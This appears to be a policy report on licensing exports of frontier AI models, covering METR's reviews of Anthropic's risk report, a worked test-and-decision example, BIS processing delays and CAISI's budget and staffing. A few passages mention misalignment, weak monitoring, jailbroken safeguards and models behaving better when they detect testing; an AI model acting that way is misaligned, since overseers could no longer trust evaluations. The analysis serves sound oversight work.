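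Applicants also choose what to submit. METR's confidence in its GPT-5 results rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which METR could not fully verify from outside. Anthropic's *Risk Report* records that the company had changed its own thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons since the previous report. There may have been good reasons for the changes, but they show that a company can move thresholds it sets itself. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

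### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside review can catch some of these problems. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes). The review addresses misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and does not address foreign misuse. It is still a good example of what an outsider can learn from a developer's own account.

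Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right but, unlike Anthropic, attributed it mostly to the models' limited capabilities and little to the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

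A licensing agency would need to know why a model was judged low-risk. If the model lacks a dangerous ability, the finding no longer applies when the developer releases a more capable one. If the model has good safeguards, the finding may carry over to the next model that uses them. If the agency recorded only "low risk", the next reviewer would not know which part of the work to repeat.

The review had serious limits, which the reviewers disclosed. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or veto publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after the company commented but changed no conclusions. Anthropic could have blocked the review's criticism and didn't, so a reader can put some trust in that criticism. The veto would have been a reason to suspect a wholly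 favorable review.

METR got much better access for its next assessment, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But the greater access also led METR to a less comfortable finding, that it was plausible the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

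The public saw less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations. A government reviewer could read the evidence in confidence, so trade secrets need not prevent a good decision, but they do make it harder for a foreign customer to check that decision.

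### From a test result to a decision

Even a good test leaves some doubt, and a reviewer has to decide how much doubt to accept. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 5% of the models that developers submit have seriously flawed safeguards. A test catches 80% of the flawed models, but it also gives a false alarm for 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

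| | Pass the test | Fail the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed safeguards | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Sound safeguards | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

Of the 865 models that pass, 10 (about 1.2%) have a serious flaw. Of the 135 that fail, 40 (about 30%) do. A failed test is therefore a strong warning, because a model that fails is about 26 times as likely to be flawed as one that passes, but more than two thirds of the models that fail are sound.

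To choose between granting and refusing a license, the reviewer needs p, the probability of a flaw after the test; H, the harm that refusing would prevent if the model is flawed; and C, the loss that refusing would cause, including lost sales and the work that customers cannot do. Refusing is the better choice when p × H is greater than C.

Suppose the harm, H, is $10 billion and the cost of refusing, C, is $200 million. After a pass, the expected harm is about $116 million, or roughly 1.2% of H. This is less than C, so the reviewer should grant the license. After a fail, the expected harm is almost $3 billion, so the reviewer should refuse until the developer fixes the flaw or shows that the alarm was false.

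With the same cost of refusing, the test would affect the decision only if H were between about $675 million and $17.3 billion. Below that range, the license would be worth granting even after a fail, and above it, refusing would be better even after a pass. An agency should work out this range before it orders a test, because if the likely harm is far outside the range, the test will delay the applicant without changing the decision.

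The quality of the test matters just as much. Suppose the test catches only 40% of flawed models, because the testers made too little effort or because models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. The probability that a model is flawed despite passing then rises from 1.2% to 3.4%, and the expected harm rises from $116 million to about $339 million. The reviewer should now refuse a model that has passed. An agency that overestimated its test would grant the license and discover the mistake only if something went wrong.

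Repeated testing can make a flawed model more likely to be approved if the applicant controls the testing. If a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing a test once, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. An applicant that submits only its best result could get most such models approved without changing them. The agency should require applicants to submit every result, or have someone else run the test.

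In the formula, H is only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If the customer could get an equally capable open model a few months later, H covers only those months. License conditions can also reduce H while keeping some of the benefits of a sale. For example, a reviewer might grant a license for a limited number of vetted users when p × H is too high for general access.

### What no test can settle

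Nobody has a long enough record of similar cases to justify an initial figure such as 5% for the share of safeguards that are flawed. FAR.AI's July test broke the safeguards on two of four models for under $300, which suggests that the true share could be much higher for some developers, but four models are too few to give a reliable rate. For now, the reviewer has to start from an informed guess, and the result after the test will depend on that guess. If the initial figure were 20% instead of 5%, the probability of a flaw after a pass would be about 5.3%.

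The harm a model could do and the losses from restricting it are even more uncertain. Economists can estimate lost sales, but it is harder to value a foreign hospital's loss of a useful tool, or to decide how much weight an American agency should give it. A jailbreak that could help someone attack a power grid might lead to no attack, or to one that kills thousands. Testers can measure how well the model performs the steps of such an attack, but not how many people would attempt it.

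Multiplying probability by harm also makes a guaranteed loss of $10 million count as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 trillion. Many people would pay much more than $10 million to avoid the second. An official who gives extra weight to rare disasters will refuse more licenses on the same evidence without making a technical mistake. Another official might reply that, with this extra weight, highly speculative disasters could justify refusing almost anything. Elected politicians are better placed than model testers to settle that disagreement.

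Foreign policy can also affect the decision. The government may want to reward an ally with early access, keep a model from a police force that would use it against dissidents, or withhold a license as a bargaining chip in trade talks. Two countries could therefore present equally good technical evidence and receive different answers. An agency that decides on foreign policy grounds should say so, because a foreign customer that believes it failed a safety test will waste months trying to pass.

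Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. That is a fair objection to secret evidence, but licensing will always need some judgment. Reviewers can make theirs easier to check by recording separate figures for the probability of harm, its severity and the benefits lost by refusing. Applicants can then tell whether they dispute the probability, which they can challenge with another test, or the value placed on a rare disaster, which more testing won't settle.

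## How long do decisions take, and how quickly would they have to come?

Good evidence is of little use if the decision comes after the model is out of date. American rules allow 90 days to decide an export license application. BIS took 62 days on average in 2025, but many chip companies report waits of more than six months. An AI developer may replace its best model in less time than that.

### The 90-day clock

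The deadlines date from Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls*, which President Clinton signed in 1995. Under the main rule, described in a White House message to Congress the same day, officials must decide every application, or send it to the President, within 90 calendar days. The current regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 750*, divides that period into steps. The 90 days start when BIS enters the application in its electronic system.

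| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application, then decides it or refers it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
| Defense, State and Energy send their recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| If the departments disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 | 58 |
| That committee votes | 11 | 69 |
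| A department may appeal to the Export Administration Review Board | 5 | 74 |
| The board, which the Commerce Secretary chairs, votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

An undisputed application should therefore take about 39 days at most. One that reaches the President uses all 90 days, and the President has no deadline for deciding.

BIS also doesn't count toward its time limits the time spent waiting for an applicant to answer questions or negotiate conditions, checking a recipient abroad, obtaining assurances from a foreign government or notifying Congress of certain sales. BIS made only 54 checks abroad before granting licenses in fiscal 2025, so these can't explain many of the delays.

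The 90-day limit rests on the 1995 order and the regulation. Exporters and BIS itself call it "statutory", which overstates its legal force. In the U.S. Code, the 2018 Act contains only a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion, that licensing should be consistent with the 1995 order, and another that Commerce should make its best efforts to decide applications within 30 days. Part 750 provides no remedy for an applicant who is still waiting on day 91.

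### How long applications really take

BIS used to be much quicker. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures on the Rise* gives an average of 23 days for fiscal 2020, and the firm's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump* gives 26 days for fiscal 2021. The head of BIS told Congress that the average was about 40 days in fiscal 2022, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, which covers 2025, has the newest official figures.

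| Period | Applications processed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 | 37,895 | 23 days |
| Fiscal 2021 | 41,446 | 26 days |
| Fiscal 2022 | – | 40 days |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days |
| Calendar 2024 | – | 60 days |
| Calendar 2025 | about 30,500 | 62 days |

In a July 29 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed BIS's current leadership for the rise from 38 days to 62. But according to BIS, the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, under the previous administration. Warren had to ask for the 2024 annual report, so outsiders could not check the 2024 average when she wrote.

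BIS presents its average of 62 days as a good result because it is well under 90, but the average covers only the applications that BIS finished. An agency that left its hardest cases undecided could therefore look faster than one that decided them.

Exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey from early 2026, had 31 useful responses, mostly from large semiconductor companies. Of those who gave an average review time, 56% put it above 180 days and 22% put it within the 90-day limit. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council that July. Two thirds had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years.

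Business groups that want faster licensing distributed both surveys, and companies with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. The surveys also cover a small and difficult part of BIS's work. The official average and the surveys can both be right if BIS handles most routine applications fairly quickly and leaves sensitive ones pending for months. An application to export a frontier model would almost certainly be sensitive.

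There is no official figure for the backlog. In an August 2025 report carried by Marine Link, an unnamed US official called it the longest in more than three decades.

The June negotiations with Anthropic brought both models back in 18 days. If the company had instead applied for a license on June 12, the 90 days would have ended on September 10. A formal procedure would need to be far quicker than the present one to be an improvement for the developer.

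### Why the waits grew

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS processed 53% more applications in 2023 than in 2013, while the division responsible for licensing went from 217 positions to 218. But workload can't explain the slower decisions in 2025, when BIS processed about a fifth fewer applications than in 2023 and took 24 days longer on average.

Part of the explanation is that BIS stopped processing applications. The law firm Buchanan's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications* (2025) reported that licensing officers had been told to "hold without action" everything filed after February 5, 2025. BIS paused and resumed processing several times that year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Licensing Has Almost Become Stagnant, Former Official Says* (2025). A 43-day government shutdown followed in the autumn.

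Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report, draws on more than 20 unnamed people who know the agency. Nearly a fifth of the licensing division's staff had left. Several of the sources said BIS head Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, although the agency handles more than a hundred a day and his predecessors rarely stepped in.

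Another person familiar with BIS denied that closer control from the top had caused a backlog, and attributed the lower number of processed licenses partly to the shutdown and partly to a 15% fall in applications. Fewer applications would explain the lower output, but they should also have shortened the waits.

Other delays come from the way departments share information. Reviewing officials told GAO that they could not easily see BIS's reports on foreign buyers, which are kept in a separate classified system. They sometimes recommended refusing an application just to start the dispute procedure, in which BIS would have to share what it knew. This can add weeks to a case that nobody really disputes.

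More staff would shorten some delays, but not those caused by a policy hold. Several companies told CSIS that applications for exports to China seemed to be finished except for final approval, which was waiting for guidance from BIS's leadership. New rules will also add work. The chip rule of November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although BIS exempted American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions.

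### An average is not a promise

A company planning a foreign launch needs to know the longest it is likely to wait for a decision, as well as the average wait. Two agencies could both average 40 days, one by deciding every application in 35 to 45 days and the other by deciding four out of five in 10 days and the remaining one in 160. Most applicants would hear sooner from the second agency, but none could safely promise a customer a delivery date.

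Decision times at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) vary widely. In fiscal 2022, applications for China took 77 days, compared with 40 for all applications. Times varied two decades earlier too. The bureau's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* gives an average of 11 days for applications that BIS decided alone and 44 days for the 86% that it sent to other departments. In the CSIS survey, companies selling mainly to China reported a median of 210 days and the others a median of 135, though only seven companies were in the second group.

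The 2025 annual report gives neither the median decision time nor the share of applications decided within 90 days. The contents page of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Fiscal Year 2023 Annual Report* lists separate sections on processing and on disputed applications, which the newer report lacks. Some companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS just to find out where their applications stood. According to Bloomberg's sources, Kessler tells companies that complain to call him. This helps only exporters who can reach the head of the agency by phone.

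### The pace of frontier models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 on June 9. OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.6 reached its first customers 17 days later, and by November outside testers were publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra. If Anthropic had applied for a license when it announced Mythos Preview, a review of average length would have ended about when Mythos 5 replaced that model. An application for Fable 5 filed on launch day would reach its 180th day on December 6, three days before the earliest date open models might be expected to match Fable 5's hacking ability.

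Models also change while customers are using them, as Fable 5 did when Anthropic gave it a new classifier. Under Part 750, a license holder needs a replacement license for any change except listed minor ones, such as a lower price or a new address in the same country. If BIS required a replacement license for a new classifier, the developer would have to either leave a known vulnerability unfixed or cut off its foreign customers until BIS approved the license.

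The number of customers is an even bigger obstacle. Suppose 100 million of Fable 5's hundreds of millions of users were abroad, and only one in a thousand of those needed an individual license. BIS would receive 100,000 applications, which would take more than three years to process at its 2025 rate. For hosted access, an agency can realistically review the model and its conditions of use once, then leave the developer to apply those conditions to each customer.

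### Why a busy agency is a slow one

Even a small number of applications can produce long waits if the reviewers have little time to spare. Suppose a team can complete 10 reviews a month, so that each takes about three days. Applications arrive at random, and some reviews take longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals) months, and the share of applications still undecided after t months is e^(−(capacity − arrivals) × t). The numbers below are invented.

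| Arrivals a month | Average time | Decided within 30 days | Decided within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a month | 86% | over 99% |
| 9 | 1 month | 63% | 95% |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 39% | 78% |

If applications rise from 8 to 9.5 a month, the team's work grows by less than a fifth, but the average wait becomes four times as long. The team can't use quiet days to work on applications that haven't arrived yet, and at 9.5 a month it has almost no spare time to catch up when several arrive together. At 10 or more a month, the queue keeps growing.

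The average in the bottom row is close to BIS's real one. BIS is much larger and more complicated than this team, but the example shows why an average of two months is not reassuring. Even with that average, more than a fifth of the applications in the example miss the 90-day limit.

A little spare capacity greatly shortens the wait. If the team in the bottom row could complete 11 reviews a month instead of 10, the average wait would fall from two months to 20 days. A pause has lasting effects because the team can clear the backlog only with its spare capacity. After a month without decisions, a team with 8 arrivals a month has 8 extra applications and can clear two of them a month, so it needs about four months to recover. With 9.5 arrivals, it would need 19 months.

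The formula probably underestimates delays at an agency that reviews AI models, because developers often release competing models within weeks of each other and applications would come in bunches. But officials could review urgent cases first, which the formula does not account for.

### What 30 days costs

In 2018, Congress stated a goal of deciding export license applications within 30 days, which is also the longest period of government access before release under Executive Order 14409. If closed models lead open ones by three months on general tasks, a 30-day review takes up a third of that lead. A 62-day review, the average in 2025, takes up about two thirds, and a 90-day review takes up nearly all of it. For hacking, where the lead is six months or more, a 30-day review takes up about a sixth at most.

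The wait for a license mainly hurts developers whose exports are approved, since those who are refused would not have made the sale anyway. BIS approved 85% of applications in fiscal 2023, so most of the waiting is for licenses that it grants. In the CSIS survey, 54% of companies said they had lost business or contracts because of delays. In Zheng's survey, 82% of companies said their pending licenses were for items with comparable foreign alternatives. These companies have an interest in saying so, but their answer is plausible for ordinary chips.

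A developer can avoid some of the delay by applying while it is still testing the model. Waiting a month for a decision is then tolerable for a new model, provided the developer can count on getting one by then. Even a week would be too long for a safeguard change that fixes a known weakness in a model already in use.

### What should happen when time runs out?

At present, an exporter whose application is overdue must keep waiting. The delay has the same effect as a refusal, except that no official has to give reasons and the exporter has no refusal to appeal.

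Automatic approval would shift the burden of delay to the government. BIS already applies a mild form of it under Part 750, treating a department that sends no recommendation within 30 days as having no objection. The rules for private imaging satellites go further. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an applicant who has heard nothing for 60 days can ask for the license, and the Commerce Secretary must grant it within three days unless there is specific, credible evidence that the applicant will break the rules.

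Automatic approval at a deadline risks letting the most applications through without a completed review when the agency is busiest. In the example above, with 9.5 applications arriving a month, a 30-day limit would let 61% through this way. An applicant with something to hide could make this more likely by submitting a very long application or a large number of them. Officials might also refuse an application on day 29 to be safe, or ask an unnecessary question to pause the time limit.

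Automatic refusal prevents dangerous approvals of this kind, but it lets officials refuse a harmless export by doing nothing. They have some reason to, since people will blame them if a model reaches a foreign army but hardly ever if a sale doesn't happen. Part 750 has a fairer version, in which someone has read the application before the refusal becomes final. When BIS intends to refuse, it must write to the applicant with its reasons and allow 20 days for a reply. The refusal becomes final on day 45 unless BIS announces that it has changed its mind.

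Whether a mistaken approval or a mistaken refusal is worse depends on the export. In the invented example used earlier for test results, 5% of models had flawed safeguards, a flaw could do $10 billion of harm, and a refusal cost $200 million. Approving such a model without review would cause $500 million of expected harm, more than the cost of refusal, so refusal is the better default. If the customers were a few vetted hospitals and the possible harm were $1 billion, the expected harm would be only $50 million, and approval would be the better default. A provider can also close a hosted account the next day but cannot recall a copy of the weights. Automatic approval is therefore a reasonable risk for hosted access by low-risk customers, but not for weights.

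Escalation sends a late case to more senior officials, so that somebody still has to decide it. The present procedure does this only when departments disagree, so if all of them ignore an application, no committee ever sees it. Warren asked in her letter whether the committees were still meeting regularly. Escalation suits a small number of hard cases, because escalating every late application would send hundreds of routine ones to the same few people, which is roughly what Bloomberg's sources say has already gone wrong.

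Published statistics carry the least risk because they don't decide any application. The House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026) would require quarterly reports to Congress with average and median times, broken down by country and type of item, and the number of applications pending for 90 days or more. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a 44 to 0 vote in favor on April 22. Representative Gregory Meeks, who wrote the bill, also offered its reporting rules as a floor amendment in June, according to the House Rules Committee (2026). The bill does not appear to have become law.

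Officials can improve such figures without working any faster. They can decide easy cases first, or return a difficult application "without action", as BIS did with 12.3% of applications in fiscal 2021. If the exporter resubmits, Part 750 treats the resubmission as a new application with a new clock. The bill would at least count calendar days from submission to decision, so stopping the clock would no longer lower the average.

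Statistics also don't help a company whose own application is late. Under the bill, Commerce "should" decide within 90 days, but all it must do for a waiting applicant is explain the delay after 120 days. By then, open models would have had about a month to overtake the applicant's model on general tasks.

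## What staff, money and access do the assessors need?

An agency can meet a 30-day deadline only if its assessors have enough staff, computers and access. In the United States, the civilian officials who test models cannot demand anything. The power to require a license belongs to other officials, who do not test models.

### Who can assess a model now

BIS can require a license, attach conditions and punish violations, but Kessler told Congress that assessing a model's risk is CAISI's job. BIS's licensing officers could hardly take it on. BIS processed roughly 30,500 applications in 2025. Even if it filled all 218 positions in its licensing division, that would be 140 applications per person, with less than two working days for each application. BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global, but that money would be for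 catching violations, not testing models.

CAISI has the testing experience. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with its predecessor in August 2024, and other companies have joined since. All the agreements are voluntary. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* notes that no statute authorizes the center, so the administration can reshape it at will. Lutnick changed its mandate in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

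The NSA has hackers, security clearances and secure buildings, though its budget is secret. It does not need a developer's consent to assess a model against its classified benchmark, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted, and it may not tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". A developer can still refuse to hand over an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wants access to "all the models" but did not name the companies taking part.

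The NSA's benchmark covers only hacking. The Energy Department and its national laboratories have the expertise on nuclear weapons, and the department's nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024. Private evaluators such as METR and FAR.AI can test any publicly sold model, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one.

### CAISI's budget

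Published figures for CAISI's budget differ mainly because of a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, out of $55 million for AI research and measurement at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to a letter from House members, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). In May 2026, the Washington think tank IFP put CAISI's funding at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan that covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, relied on IFP's figure. The loan period ended on September 30. In November, an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gave the allocation as $10 million a year.

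CAISI does not appear to publish its headcount, but its budget limits how many people it can employ. IFP estimates that one technical expert costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10 million pays for 28 experts and nothing else. With IFP's further allowances for overheads, contractors and computing, the number falls to about 22.

In June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to put the center into law with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many critical technical experts the center could hire. Keeping that cap would be odd if the center started assessing license applications.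 The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* makes the largest proposal, an expanded center with its own high-security computers.

| Budget or proposal | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Allocation reported in November 2026 | $10 million |
| Fiscal 2026, including the loan | about $15 million |
| House bill | $20 million |
| IFP's "limited" center | $26 million |
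| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's "equipped" center | $84 million |
| Sexton's minimum, and Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists' expanded center | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

IFP's cost estimates cover the tasks in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which include testing new models and writing standards. They don't cover reviewing license applications, so a licensing role would cost extra. The sums are still small by the standards of export control. The $179 million increase BIS wants for enforcement would pay for IFP's equipped center twice.

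The administration could also increase CAISI's funding without Congress. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop (2026)). According to IFP, NIST has about $1.1 billion a year for its laboratories and considerable discretion over roughly 70% of it. Moving some of that money to CAISI would mean cutting other research, but it would be quicker than waiting for a bill.

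### The British institute

The Associated Press puts the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute at about eight times CAISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year. On its website in 2025, the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also had access to public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers.

The British institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had evaluated more than 30 frontier models in two years. CAISI had evaluated more than 40 by the following May, with much less money. These totals are poor measures of how thorough the tests were, since an evaluation can be an afternoon with a standard set of questions or a month of attempts to break the safeguards. More money doesn't prevent mistakes either, since the better-funded British institute left internet access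 on during its test of Mythos 5.

IFP's figure of $84 million, which is close to what Britain spends, is a better guide to the budget the assessors need than its figure of $850 million a year. The larger figure is what the United States would spend if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. But both countries test the same few models, and the work does not grow with the size of the government.

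The British government gave the institute no legal power to demand a model, so the institute also relies on voluntary access, which American export controls could take away. The June 12 letter made no exception for allied governments' testers, although the institute had helped to test Fable 5. A licensing system that did not exempt such testers would lose some of its best outside evidence.

### What one assessment uses up

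Some people in the industry wanted the government to have only 14 days with a model before release, rather than the 30 that Executive Order 14409 allows, according to a note by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Two cases from the summer suggest that two or three weeks can be enough. Anthropic trained its new classifier, and CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, within the 18 days that the controls lasted. OpenAI reportedly got a green light for GPT-5.6 eleven days after the preview began, though officials had started work on the model earlier. In both cases, senior officials were waiting for the result and the developer's engineers were in Washington to help. An ordinary applicant could not count on the same attention.

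Testers need access to the model with and without its safeguards. They also need to know how the classifiers work, or they will spend much of their time finding out by trial and error. If testers receive a model 30 days before launch, the company may still be changing its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. CAISI could not double its own staff in a month to keep up.

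Assessing a model takes a lot of expert time. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch, and 1,000 hours is about a month's work for six people. IFP notes that evaluators must try different tools and setups to bring out a model's full ability. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it solved a task by brute force or failed only because the question was flawed. AI can do some of this reading, but assessors should be wary of using an applicant's model to evaluate its own test results.

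These experts are hard to hire. IFP bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, and says senior researchers would need more. Anyone who works with the classified benchmark also needs a security clearance, which can take many months. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, IFP expects CAISI to borrow specialists from the Energy Department or Homeland Security rather than employ its own.

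Computing is a smaller part of the budget, but the money for it can run out quickly. IFP sets it at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $6 million a year for the equipped center and $1 million on a budget of $15 million. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, OpenAI's 700,000-hour search of GPT-5.6 for jailbreaks would cost $1.4 million, more than CAISI's annual computing budget.

A foreign intelligence service would want to steal an unreleased model with its safeguards off. If CAISI holds a copy, it needs computers that can withstand a determined attack, which helps explain the set-up cost in the Federation of American Scientists' proposal. Running the tests on the developer's machines would spare the government that expense, but the developer may be able to see the test questions.

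Assessors must also repeat some tests after each fix. Testing a new classifier may take only a few days, enough to rerun the known attacks, try variations and count false alarms on ordinary work. IFP expects a set of tests to run "for many years" before it needs major updates. That seems optimistic for hacking, where OpenAI matched Anthropic's exceptional April model by the end of June, so assessors will have to keep writing harder questions.

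Suppose, purely for illustration, that a full assessment takes ten people one month. The 22 experts that CAISI can afford could then carry out two assessments at a time, or 24 a year, leaving two people for retests, standards, foreign models and all other work. More than two launches in the same month would create a queue.

### Relying on the developer

On June 30, Anthropic promised staff and computing power that would fill some of these gaps. It also offered tests and tools that officials could use on other companies' models.

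Assessors can't avoid relying on developers for some help, because the people who built a new model know it best. But an engineer who helps choose the tests can steer them away from a weak spot, perhaps unintentionally. A company can also withdraw donated computing after an unfavorable result. And because smaller developers can't donate as much, assessors may end up with tools that suit the largest companies' models.

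An agency could let a developer's staff explain the system and fix technical faults, but not let them choose the tests or score the answers. It could pay for computing from a common fund rather than accept it from the company under review.

Outside testers could supply staff without this dependence. However, the advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no market in independent private assurance exists yet, so the government must do the checking at first and should approve any private firms that take over later. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would use private auditors called Independent Verification Organizations. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. Sexton warns that these auditors could end up approving models without real scrutiny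 because the developers pay them, and that they would have more difficulty than a government agency in getting access to classified information. An agency could reduce the first problem by assigning an auditor to each applicant instead of letting the applicant choose.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes instead giving the work to federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The plan's weakness is that the Defense Department would choose the assessors and already pays them, so they would not be independent of the department that was fighting Anthropic in court. The federation's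 *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* also proposes a research center under the Commerce Department, with export controls among its tasks. That center would likewise depend on the department that issues the licenses.

Rotating staff would keep testers from growing too close to one company. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years. Five years is far too long for AI, but frequent rotation is difficult when only a few people know how to test a particular system. Existing law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits for limited periods, which would make rotation easier. Agencies would also need a rule against testers taking a job with an applicant soon afterwards.

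### Who the testers answer to

Testers also need some independence from the officials who use their results. The Federation of American Scientists objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The NSA had pressed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so it was not a neutral judge of that model.

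CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, but the White House has become more involved in CAISI since the spring. The administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized a report in The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. Their two offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so officials who negotiate with developers may now also supervise the testing of their models.

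The Associated Press reported that some critics fear political influence over CAISI's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, and CAISI is poorly placed to resist pressure because it has no permanent leader. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its test reports. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop.

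Testers could protect their findings simply by signing and dating them before the licensing officer adds intelligence or foreign policy considerations. Senior officials could still refuse a license for a model that had done well in testing, but they could not change the findings to match their decision.

### Could applicants pay?

Congress dealt with a similar shortage at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA when they submit a drug and pay further annual fees. The FDA used the money to hire hundreds of reviewers. In return for the fees, it accepted targets that rose over five years to deciding 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority ones within six. The FDA could not collect the fees if Congress cut its ordinary budget below a set level,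 so the fees had to add to public funding.

GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Approval times had already been falling slowly before the law, so the fees don't account for the whole drop.

The evidence on safety is mixed. GAO found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% for those approved in 1985–1992 to 3.5% for those approved in 1993–2000. Withdrawals are rare, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Withdrawal rates also exclude harm from drugs that stay on sale. In *The Risk We Bear* (2008), the economist Mary Olson found more serious reported side effects for drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access had saved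 at least 140,000 years of life, against an extreme upper estimate of 56,000 lost to drugs later withdrawn. On those figures, the law did more good than harm, even if faster review made drugs somewhat less safe.

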